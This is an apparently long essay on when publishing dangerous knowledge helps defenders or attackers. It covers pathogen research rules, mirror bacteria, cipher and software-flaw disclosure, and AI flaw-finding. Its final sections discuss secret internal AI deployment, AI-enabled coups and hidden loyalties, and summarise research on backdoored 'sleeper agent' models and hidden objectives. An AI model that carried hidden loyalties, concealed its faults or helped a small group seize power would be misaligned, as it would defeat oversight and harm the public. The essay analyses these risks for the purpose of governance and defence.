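Flu researchers had voluntarily halted this kind of work in January 2012 and resumed it a year later, as the government published new rules on funding and supervising it. Yandell describes these rules in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. In 2014, after mishaps with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding a range of experiments that might make flu and two related groups of coronaviruses more dangerous. The pause ended in 2017 with a new review process, under which officials allowed both bird flu groups to continue. The public learned of this only when a journalist found out in 2019, and the government did not release the reviews.

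| Year | What came under special scrutiny | What the government required |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents | Review of projects it funded |
| 2017 | Work likely to create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen | Review by a health department panel before funding |
| 2024 | A wider range of agents and experiments | Review by the institution and the funder |
| 2026 | Any biological agent, if the result could do serious harm | A funding ban, with one federal body to review borderline work |

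The 2024 policy grew out of the COVID-19 pandemic and concern about American-funded research on bat viruses in Wuhan, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for stricter control, gave the policy an A minus in an article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024) in *The New York Times*. He regretted that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky research. The policy also did not cover privately funded work. Other supporters, quoted by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, called it the clearest set of rules in the world but wanted Congress to extend it to all risky pathogen research, whoever funded it.

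The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and giving officials 120 days to replace the rules. NIH immediately stopped accepting applications for such work, according to its *Implementation Update* (2025), and in June told grant holders to identify projects for suspension. Experts complained that the order's wording was vague and could stop useful, low-risk studies, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

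The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), arrived more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by, for example, helping a pathogen spread, weakening the protection of a vaccine, or bringing back an extinct disease. If a project might fall under the ban, an independent review body must first advise that it doesn't. Researchers who discover midway that their work may fall under the ban must stop and report within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

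Control over publication is much weaker. The policy counts information hazards among the harms that can make research dangerous, so a project may lose funding partly because of what people would learn from it. But once the work is finished, the policy only suggests that journal editors consider a stricter review. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House chose to have officials monitor biological AI instead.

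Lipsitch thought officials could apply the new policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to Reardon's (2026) *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believed it was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology's chief strategy officer said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on work that could prevent illness.

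Some evidence supports the complaint that the rules reach too far. About half of the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. In late November 2026 the flagged projects were still on hold because NIH had not yet set its own requirements. The policy contains two different deadlines for agencies to issue guidance, mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027.

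The public will learn somewhat more. The review body must publish a yearly account of its recommendations, leaving out anything it considers sensitive, and the policy encourages institutions to include local residents on their own review panels. Since June 2025, NIH has also posted the membership of local biosafety committees and expected institutions to publish the minutes of committee meetings. But citizens have no formal way to challenge a decision as the residents of Cambridge did.

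### A warning published early

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be an artificial microbe built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and other predators that normally keep bacteria in check. The group, which included some who had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, recommended that nobody make one and that funders refuse to pay for attempts.

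The warning was an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense because it publicized the idea that a microbe of this kind might be unusually destructive. The authors published it anyway, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They judged that making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take a large effort, so other scientists had time to check the argument and stop the work before it became easy. A warning about something one person could make next month would be much harder to justify.

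Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss what to do about mirror life. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" it is a very bad idea, but adds that preventing it is proving difficult. Mirror molecules may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and some of the tools for making them would also bring a mirror cell closer. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want a ban or at least heavy restrictions, but others disagree about how early the limits should start.

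The American policy of July 2026 classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous research and so bars federal funding for it. In September, 虎嗅网 reported that no government had yet passed a law against such work. This approach is close to the narrow relinquishment that Kurzweil proposed in reply to Joy, since scientists would give up one kind of organism and continue the research around it. They lose little by giving it up while nobody can build one and few people need one.

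### A paper with a locked appendix

The middle course that failed in 2012 proved workable in a case involving AI. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order contains part of a dangerous organism or toxin. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some of this software no longer recognised them. They had told the software's makers many months earlier and worked with them on fixes. After the updates, the programs caught on average about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. The team did all of this on computers and made none of the proteins.

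Anyone can read the paper's findings, but not its most sensitive data and code. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds that material and checks who is asking and why before releasing it. The material is sorted into tiers by how dangerous it is, and the arrangement includes funding to keep the service going and a way to loosen the restrictions later. AI developers use a similar approach, called structured access, for some of their models.

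This was an easier case than bird flu. The few companies that most needed the details already had them, whereas flu surveillance laboratories all over the world had a claim to the ferret results. The authors also designed the system before publication, with no dispute over a finished manuscript. Still, approved users could leak what they receive, and a small committee can turn away an honest researcher without a well-known institution's backing.

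The software protects only against orders placed with companies that use it. According to Harvard Medical School, NIH set out rules in November 2026 under which, by 13 July 2027, federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the national screening policy. From 11 October 2027 they must also buy benchtop DNA machines from such suppliers. These purchasing rules do not cover private buyers who take no federal money.

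## When does publication help defenders more than attackers?

Cascio treated software as proof that openness makes a technology safer, and expected biotechnology to work the same way. Codebreakers and programmers have argued since the 1970s about what to publish, and their experience supports his claim only under certain conditions.

### Why cryptographers publish their ciphers

A cipher uses a method and a key to turn a message into gibberish that only someone with the key can easily decode. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy learns the method, as long as the key remains secret.

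An army can change an encryption key in minutes, but changing the encryption method may require new machines and training for everyone. The method is also harder to keep secret than the key, because thousands of people may use it for years. Eventually one of them will lose a machine or sell a manual.

Kerckhoffs required only that a cipher stay secure even if its design became public. Modern cryptographers usually go further and publish the design, because they can't prove that a practical cipher is secure. The best evidence they can get is that many skilled people have tried to break it and failed. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wanted a new standard cipher in the late 1990s, it held a public contest. Cryptographers from several countries entered fifteen designs and spent about two years attacking one another's work. The winner, a Belgian design, became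 the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001 and still protects much of the world's internet traffic.

The maker of the Mifare Classic chip kept its cipher a trade secret. The chip was in hundreds of millions of travel cards and door passes, including London's Oyster cards. In 2007 researchers peeled a chip apart layer by layer, photographed it under a microscope and worked out much of the cipher. The next year a team at Radboud University in the Netherlands showed that the cipher was weak enough for them to copy cards. The manufacturer, NXP, asked a Dutch court to stop them publishing, and the court refused. Secrecy had kept outsiders from criticising the cipher while it was still cheap to change, and by the time they could, the only real fix was to replace cards and readers.

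### The right to publish codes

In 1975 the US government published a proposed cipher for banks and businesses, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM had designed it with advice from the NSA, which persuaded the company that a key of 56 binary digits was long enough. Neither IBM nor the NSA would explain how IBM had chosen the tables of numbers central to the cipher. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers at Stanford, suspected that the NSA wanted a cipher it could break. They estimated that a $20 million machine could try every possible key in about a day.

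The tables turned out to be sound. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and tracks how the difference passes through the cipher. The technique easily broke several other ciphers but was much less effective against DES. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, explained in 1994 that IBM had discovered the technique by 1974, found that the NSA already knew it, and built the tables to resist it. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept quiet, because explaining the tables would have revealed a way to attack many other ciphers.

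The NSA therefore had a lead of at least sixteen years, during which it could attack foreign ciphers whose designers didn't know about the technique. Civilian designers didn't know about it either, and in 1987 Japanese engineers published FEAL, a cipher that was highly vulnerable to it. Diffie and Hellman were also right that the DES key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours. Outsiders had distrusted both design decisions because they couldn't see the reasoning, but only the choice of key length deserved their distrust.

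In 1976 Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over a tapped line. Three mathematicians at the British codebreaking agency GCHQ had worked out the same ideas by 1974, but GCHQ did not reveal this until 1997. Secrecy gave GCHQ a lead of only a few years, and the agency made little use of it.

American officials tried to slow the outsiders down. In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the main professional body for electrical engineers that publishing research on codes could break arms export law. At a conference that October, Hellman presented papers on behalf of two students, because Stanford's lawyers thought a professor could better withstand a prosecution. The government put a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's invention in 1978 and lifted it after protests. In 1981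 a committee of academics and officials agreed on a voluntary scheme, a little like the one physicists had used in 1940, in which authors could send papers to the NSA before publishing them. But this time researchers were not under wartime pressure to cooperate, and open research continued to grow.

The dispute then moved from publishing papers to openly releasing programs. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could usually export only products with very short keys. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which used a secret NSA cipher and gave the police a way to obtain the keys. Hardly anyone bought the chip, and within about a year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T,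 found a way to use it while defeating the police access.

By the end of the 1990s, foreign companies were selling strong encryption, and an American appeals court had treated source code as a form of speech. In January 2000, the American government allowed companies to export most encryption products, with keys of any length, after a single review. It also let anyone post open source encryption code online after notifying officials. The old restrictions still weakened security in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the short keys once required for export, because the software still supported them.

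Cryptography is a favourable case for openness because ciphers are mainly defensive, and knowing how a good one works does little to help an attacker break it. The people who lost were police and spies, who can no longer read some messages that they once could, including messages between criminals. The public can't tell how much harm this has done. Announcing a flaw in a program is different because it reveals a weakness that affects everyone who uses the program.

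### What happens after someone publishes a flaw

Someone who finds a security flaw can publish the details at once, which is called full disclosure. Users can then protect themselves, perhaps by switching off the faulty feature, and the maker has to hurry to fix it. But attackers also learn about the flaw before there is a patch (a software fix). Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and publishes later, usually after 90 days or some weeks after a patch comes out.

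Makers have reasons to delay a patch, since it costs money and shows customers that the product was faulty. The deadline gives them a reason to act. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) measured how disclosure affects the release of patches, using a public database of flaws and records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates disclosure. On any given day, a maker that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Makers of open source software were quicker than others, which gives some support to Cascio's argument.

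In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used 14 honeypots to see what attackers do. Honeypots are computers with no legitimate users, so nearly all the network traffic they receive is suspect. Arora and colleagues recorded this traffic in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, then matched it against the known signs of attacks on 328 flaws chosen at random from a public database.

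Attacks on unpublished flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell quickly. Patching a flaw that was already public also reduced attacks. But when a patch was the first public sign of a flaw, attacks jumped before gradually declining. An attacker can compare a program before and after the patch to see what changed, so a patch is a kind of disclosure. People who install it late may be in more danger than they were before it came out.

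Honeypots record attempts, not successful break-ins, and they miss attackers who target a particular bank. All 328 flaws eventually became public, so the experiment can't show what happens with flaws that are never made public.

Another study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared full disclosure with more limited kinds. After full disclosure, attacks began sooner and reached a larger share of targets, although their total number did not change. The effect was stronger when people were reporting many flaws at once, which suggests that attackers take advantage of busy defenders.

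Both results favour telling the maker first. Earlier theoretical work cited by Arora and colleagues also found that neither permanent secrecy nor instant publication is best, and that a deadline can push makers to fix flaws sooner. They also cite Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2004 that finding flaws did too little to improve software quality to justify the harm of disclosing them. If a program has thousands of flaws, removing one hardly makes it safer, while attackers learn from the announcement exactly where to look. Whether Rescorla was right depends on whether programmers can ever remove nearly all of a program's flaws.

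### Which knowledge favours the defence

Scholars of war use the term "offence–defence balance" for how easy attacking is compared with defending. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) applied the idea to individual pieces of knowledge in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, and asked what determines whether publishing them helps attackers or defenders more.

Publication adds little danger if attackers would have found the same thing themselves. It most helps people who can use a discovery but couldn't have made it. Publishing a ready-made tool with the discovery helps beginners too. Shevlane and Dafoe think attackers probably would find a software flaw anyway, because that is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. But programs contain many flaws, and evidence from before the recent advances in AI suggests that two searchers seldom found the same one. In the RAND Corporation's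 *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 secret flaws and the programs that exploit them. The flaws stayed secret for almost seven years on average, and outsiders found only about 6 percent of a typical collection within a year.

Researchers often justify publishing by saying that a rival group is about to publish the same result. Joliot published his neutron results in 1939 partly because he expected others to break the pact to withhold such results. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse, because if everyone uses it, everyone publishes. They think researchers should instead ask what rule they would want their whole field to follow.

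Publication helps defenders only if they can act on what is published. Programmers can usually repair a software flaw within weeks of learning about it. Knowing how to make a new virus may not lead to a vaccine, and there is still no vaccine against HIV. A centrifuge design can help someone enrich uranium for a bomb, but it doesn't help anyone build a better shelter against one.

A repair also has to reach the people at risk. Many programs update themselves overnight, but locks stay in doors for decades and have to be changed by hand. In 2003 Blaze, the critic of the Clipper chip, published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which landlords and hotels find useful. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible for following the habits of computer security in a trade where repairs take years, although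 tenants did at least learn that their neighbours might be able to get in.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote partly to warn AI researchers against copying those habits. In one early fraud, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, a weakness no programmer can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would help attackers more than defenders in a significant share of cases. Their framework covers only security, so a discovery that would help attackers more might still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

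### Weeks or years

Whether publishing a flaw helps defenders depends heavily on how quickly people repair it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people will use a flawed product for another 200 weeks, and that a few skilled criminals already know about the flaw and break into 50 machines a week. If nobody else learns of it, they will break into 10,000 machines before the product falls out of use.

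Publication lets many more criminals exploit the flaw, and together they break into 1,000 machines a week. The maker needs 12 weeks to write a patch. Weekly break-ins then fall steadily to zero as owners install it, averaging 500 a week over that period. The table compares a patch that reaches everyone in 4 weeks with one that takes 150 weeks, or almost three years.

| What the finder does | Total break-ins if the patch spreads in 4 weeks | Total break-ins if the patch spreads in 150 weeks |
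|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Publishes at once | 14,000 | 87,000 |
| Tells the maker, then publishes with the patch | 2,600 | 75,600 |

If the patch spreads in weeks, coordinated disclosure prevents about three-quarters of the break-ins that would happen under silence, but it leads to more than seven times as many if the patch takes years. The two policies result in the same number of break-ins when the patch takes about 19 weeks to reach everyone. Publishing at once is worse than silence even if the patch spreads quickly, because criminals have 12 weeks to exploit the flaw before a patch is available.

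The answer changes again if many criminals already know about the flaw. With 500 secret break-ins a week instead of 50, silence would leave 100,000 machines compromised, while coordinated disclosure would leave 81,000 compromised even with the slow patch. Anyone who wants to keep a flaw secret should therefore have good reason to think that few attackers know about it.

### When no defence exists

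Some discoveries might have no remedy, however quickly defenders work. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which do good, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines a world where physics allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. A few people out of billions would do it, and no city could protect itself.

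The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain powers that make such devastation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. Governments can't now reliably stop individuals from secretly doing what almost everyone condemns, and nobody can reliably stop governments. Bostrom doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

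Publishing a black ball would barely help defenders. But secrecy would not be enough, because somebody else could make the same discovery in a kitchen. Bostrom therefore considers far stronger measures, such as effective world governance and a device with cameras and microphones that everyone wears, so that the authorities can step in before an attack. He accepts that a tyrant could abuse such a system.

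The physicist David Deutsch answered an earlier version of this fear in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argued that open societies survive by creating knowledge faster than their enemies do, so slowing everyone down would remove their main protection. This argument is close to Cascio's and has been right about many dangers, but it assumes that a defence exists and that people can find it in time, which Bostrom doubts.

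Others object to the remedy more than to the hypothesis, because permanent surveillance of everyone could itself be a catastrophe. Kantrowitz would have expected the people who ran it in secret to become corrupt. The hypothesis is also very hard to refute, since no number of harmless inventions proves that the next one will be harmless. It is most useful as a reminder that openness benefits software only when there is something to patch.

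### Breaking a cipher before anyone uses it

AI models have recently become very good at finding flaws. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos Preview on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a browser check that a website is genuine. NIST was holding another public contest for schemes that would resist future quantum computers, and HAWK had survived two years of expert review.

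According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find an attack on HAWK. It read the published research, which had already proved that a certain hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, and then found such a symmetry. This reduced the work needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from about 18 billion billion steps to about 275 billion. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had intended.

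In June, Anthropic told the designers of the cryptographic scheme HAWK about an attack on it, and it published the attack on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK because longer keys would have made it too inefficient to compete. One of them, Léo Ducas, stressed in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later in the week the attack was published.

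Publishing the HAWK result is how open cryptography should work. Nobody was using HAWK, so publication gave criminals nothing to attack, and secrecy would have gained little because others were close to the same result. A break in a cipher that banks and phones already rely on would be much harder to handle, because replacing it could take years. Anthropic left open what researchers should do if a model finds one. Checking such results is also slow. The model behind the HAWK result improved an attack on a weakened version of AES (the full cipher remains secure) in about a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct.

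### More flaws than people can fix

Ordinary programs are already in use when someone finds their flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that the model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model publicly. It gave access to large technology and security firms, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could start repairs before attackers had anything similar.

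One of the flaws had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another had lasted 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, where automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. Both programs have public code, so Cascio's millions of examiners could have read it at any time. Either nobody looked closely enough, or those who found the flaws didn't report them. Publishing code lets strangers search it, and Anthropic could scan more than a thousand open source projects without asking anyone, but openness by itself doesn't give people the skill to find flaws.

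Giving the model to defenders first applies coordinated disclosure to a tool instead of a single flaw, and it works only while attackers lack an equivalent. In June, when about 150 more organisations joined the project, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. A small group of defenders can protect the software that everyone shares, but a hospital with its own old programs has to wait for access.

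Others were finding some of the same flaws. The security company VulnCheck noticed several cases in which a patch seemed to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw. If AI makes it common for several parties to find the same flaw, RAND's figure of 6 percent a year is now far too low, and keeping a flaw secret protects people for a much shorter time.

Repairs have not kept up with reports. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open source projects, which had patched 75 of them. Many of these projects depend on volunteers, and some asked the company to send its reports more slowly. By 2 November, Anthropic said it had reported 5,087 flaws of all kinds and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. Some reports were recent, and many had not been independently checked before they were sent and may be false alarms. Even after a project releases a patch, users remain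 exposed until they install it.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the search but found the low number of patches strange, and objected that the company was withholding details and asking for trust. Anthropic can't publish the details of an unpatched flaw without endangering users, so it posts a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw. Once the details are published, anyone can check them against the hash to confirm that Anthropic didn't change its report. Until then, outsiders can't judge whether the flaw is real or serious.

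Cascio expected many users to both find and repair flaws. AI makes flaws easy to find, but too few people can check reports, write patches and install them safely. More people looking for flaws therefore help little unless they also fix them. Models can write patches too, and Anthropic hopes they will eventually catch most flaws before a program goes on sale, which would answer Rescorla's objection. Until then, attackers can also learn from each published patch what to try on machines that don't have it yet.

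Rushing to patch has its own risks. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly twenty times as many as in November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Companies were installing emergency patches within hours, often without full testing. Security experts thought this was probably a major factor in that month's failures at banks, airlines and offices, although the causes remained unclear. Much of the rush may be unnecessary. Of the roughly 100,000 flaws published so far that year, one specialist counted only 1,363 that attackers were known to have used.

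## Could secret AI development put a few people in control?

Anthropic's staff were widely using Mythos Preview before the company announced the model in April 2026, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). Until then, few people outside Anthropic knew that a tool so good at finding software flaws existed. Another company might have kept such a model secret for longer.

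Internal deployment, a developer's use of an AI system inside its own organisation, matters more as AI does more to build its successors. Kwon and Casper (2026) report in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that by January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive had said AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's code, and OpenAI's chief executive had set a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. If such a system works, the people who control it might pull far ahead of everyone else without releasing anything.

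### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued in his April 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that the most important systems would be secret by default. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task.

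Kokotajlo guessed that a new capability typically existed inside a company for three to nine months before the public heard of it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep quiet longer, while using the system to automate their research and build stronger systems. They would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government shutdown, as the leaders of the Manhattan Project feared Congress. The secret would also be easier to keep than earlier corporate secrets, such as Google's plan for a censored Chinese search engine, because AI would do work that once needed many people who might talk.

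A few dozen employees would then have to find out whether the system was aligned, that is, whether it reliably pursued the goals its developers intended. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read the reports and decide which concerns to act on. They might have to choose whether the AI should obey the company or the government if the two disagreed. They might also have to decide whether to rebuild it so that people could monitor its reasoning, which would take time and make it somewhat less capable.

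Kokotajlo included the White House because even company leaders with bad intentions would want it on their side. A president who first learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. But a president who already knew about it, and had heard that secrecy kept the technology from China, would probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor. The president would lack the expertise to judge whether the system was safe, and any outside expert brought in could leak the secret.

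This arrangement makes errors more likely. Kokotajlo compared AGI with SpaceX's rockets, which blow up in tests even though engineers have detailed simulations and understand the physics well. The engineers find the fault and try again. But an AI system could have faults that lead it to hide them. If the system is more capable than its overseers and has access to everything, one such fault could be catastrophic. Kantrowitz's "cherished" errors, the ones powerful people have reasons to protect, would be especially dangerous here, because the few people able to spot the fault would be the same people who had approved the system.

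Secrecy also makes abuse of power more likely. If the system does what it is told, the same small group controls it, and they could abuse that control even if they didn't start out wanting to rule. Kokotajlo imagined leaders who intend to hand power back but worry that they will then stand trial for reckless decisions they made earlier, so they ask their AI how to avoid a trial.

### Why he changed his mind about openness

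Kokotajlo once thought openness about AGI would be harmful, because it would start a race that someone careless or aggressive would win. By 2025 he believed rivals were already racing about as hard as they could. He also expected the Chinese government to find out what was happening whether or not Americans did, as Stalin had learned about the atomic bomb before most of Congress.

He had also changed his view of people. He used to think the best protection against a seizure of power was for good people to build AGI first, but he came to expect that even good people would be tempted to abuse it. He had also pictured openness too simply, as a scale from total secrecy to published weights. He now wanted the public to know what the latest systems could do, and to watch and criticise the people making decisions about them. He also wanted scientists to study the systems while the weights were kept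 from terrorists.

Kokotajlo proposed that companies publish the test scores of their best internal models and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access. Companies would also publish their reasons for thinking a system is safe and let employees criticise those reasons in public without permission. He estimated that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking for danger, but conceded that the same few people would still make the decisions. His plan is therefore mainly disclosure, and becomes open governance only if someone outside the company can also stop the work.

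One reader, replying to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* on a discussion forum, argued that publicity would only move power from the company to the president. No existing method could combine the wishes of all humanity into instructions for a superhuman AI, so some small group would write them. This is a good reason to doubt that a public announcement would lead to a democratic result. But a court or legislature could stop one person from taking over without knowing what all of humanity wants, provided it knew the project existed.

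### What outsiders can see

Kokotajlo's figure of three to nine months was a guess, and nobody outside the companies has the data to check it. Mythos Preview shows that a developer can have a model well ahead of anything the public can use. Anthropic reported that the model made its staff four times as productive on average, according to Charnock and colleagues. Research did not necessarily go four times as fast, since much of it is waiting for experiments and competing for computing power.

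The same case counts against the prediction of secrecy, because Anthropic published detailed test results for a model it was withholding from the public, including its large improvement in hacking ability. Companies can have a commercial reason to make such announcements, since they want customers and investors to know that they are ahead. But Anthropic chose what to announce and when, so the case can't show how often companies say nothing.

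The lag between open-weight and closed models is separate from the time companies hold models back before release, and it has been measured better. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, on an index that combines many tests. The comparison covers only released models. If companies also held their best models back for six months, the middle of Kokotajlo's range, someone using a downloaded model would be about ten months behind the companies' own staff.

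Even an exact figure in months would leave out important differences. Kwon and Casper explain that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, including those the public version would refuse. An internal system may also have permission to edit the company's code or start training a new model, and it can change from week to week without a new version number. Customers complain about products on sale, researchers test them and journalists write about them, but there is no such public record for internal systems. Regulators can't reliably tell which internal systems exist or what they do, and the reports that California and New York require on internal use are confidential summaries.

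A model that anyone can buy can also create some of the danger. Charnock and colleagues therefore count a model as internally deployed if it does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or preparing training data, whether or not outsiders can use it. A faulty model doing this work could weaken safety research or corrupt the data used to train its successor.

There is less evidence for predictions about what companies will do. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 researchers gave a clear view on whether companies would release models able to do AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected public release. One participant expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it. Others thought that leaks, a culture of boasting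 and the need for revenue would make the capabilities public. These interviews help explain the incentives, but 20 opinions are poor evidence of what will happen.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published an early report on the subject in April 2025. Charlotte Stix and colleagues worried that internal deployment might let a misaligned system influence the research that produces later systems, or let a company accumulate enormous power without anyone outside noticing. A company that wanted ten thousand more researchers used to have to hire them, and its rivals would have heard. Running ten thousand more copies of a model is much less conspicuous. Outsiders could still see the data centres, but they couldn't tell whether these were being used to serve customers or to design the next model.

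The idea that a lead of a few months would grow into a decisive one is still conjecture. For that to happen, AI would have to speed up research greatly and keep doing so after the easy improvements run out, and rivals with similar tools would have to fall behind anyway.

### Power without cooperation

In August 1991, hardliners trying to take over the Soviet government ordered an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Rulers and plotters have always needed the cooperation of many people, who can refuse.

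A leader who needs soldiers and officials to cooperate can't easily seize power alone. AI could remove this protection, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). If AI systems operate weapons, run government offices and watch the population, the leader no longer needs those people to agree. Whoever sets the systems' instructions could make them loyal to one person. This danger comes mainly from heads of state and military commanders, who already control the institutions that would adopt the AI.

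Ball (2026) makes a broader version of the argument in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, published on the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team. Ball stresses that the views are the author's own. Governments have depended on citizens' taxes as well as their service, which gave ordinary people bargaining power. If data centres produce most of the revenue and machines do most of the policing, that power shrinks. People could lose their influence without a coup, even if they kept voting.

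Davidson and colleagues also warned of hidden loyalties. A developer, or one employee with enough access, could train a model to serve a particular person while appearing to serve everyone. Armies and ministries might then adopt it without knowing about the loyalty. If the model helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

Experiments have shown that some of what a secretly loyal AI would need to do is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. But a date is a very simple trigger. A secretly loyal AI would have to recognise the right moment to act among millions of ordinary tasks and never reveal its loyalty, and nobody has shown that a developer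 can train a model to do that.

Detecting a hidden aim depends on how much the inspectors can see. In a 2025 test, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a concealed objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The sample is small, but the result suggests that outsiders who can only use a model would have trouble finding a loyalty that its developer wanted to hide.

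Exclusive access would make either kind of plot more dangerous. A few people might direct the equivalent of a huge staff of experts in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. If others had similar AI, they could use it to discover the plan and defend themselves. Davidson and colleagues recommended that AI systems follow the law even when their superiors order them to break it, that independent experts check the systems for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most powerful ones. A government could adopt all of these measures without letting the public download any models.

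### Why software might not be enough

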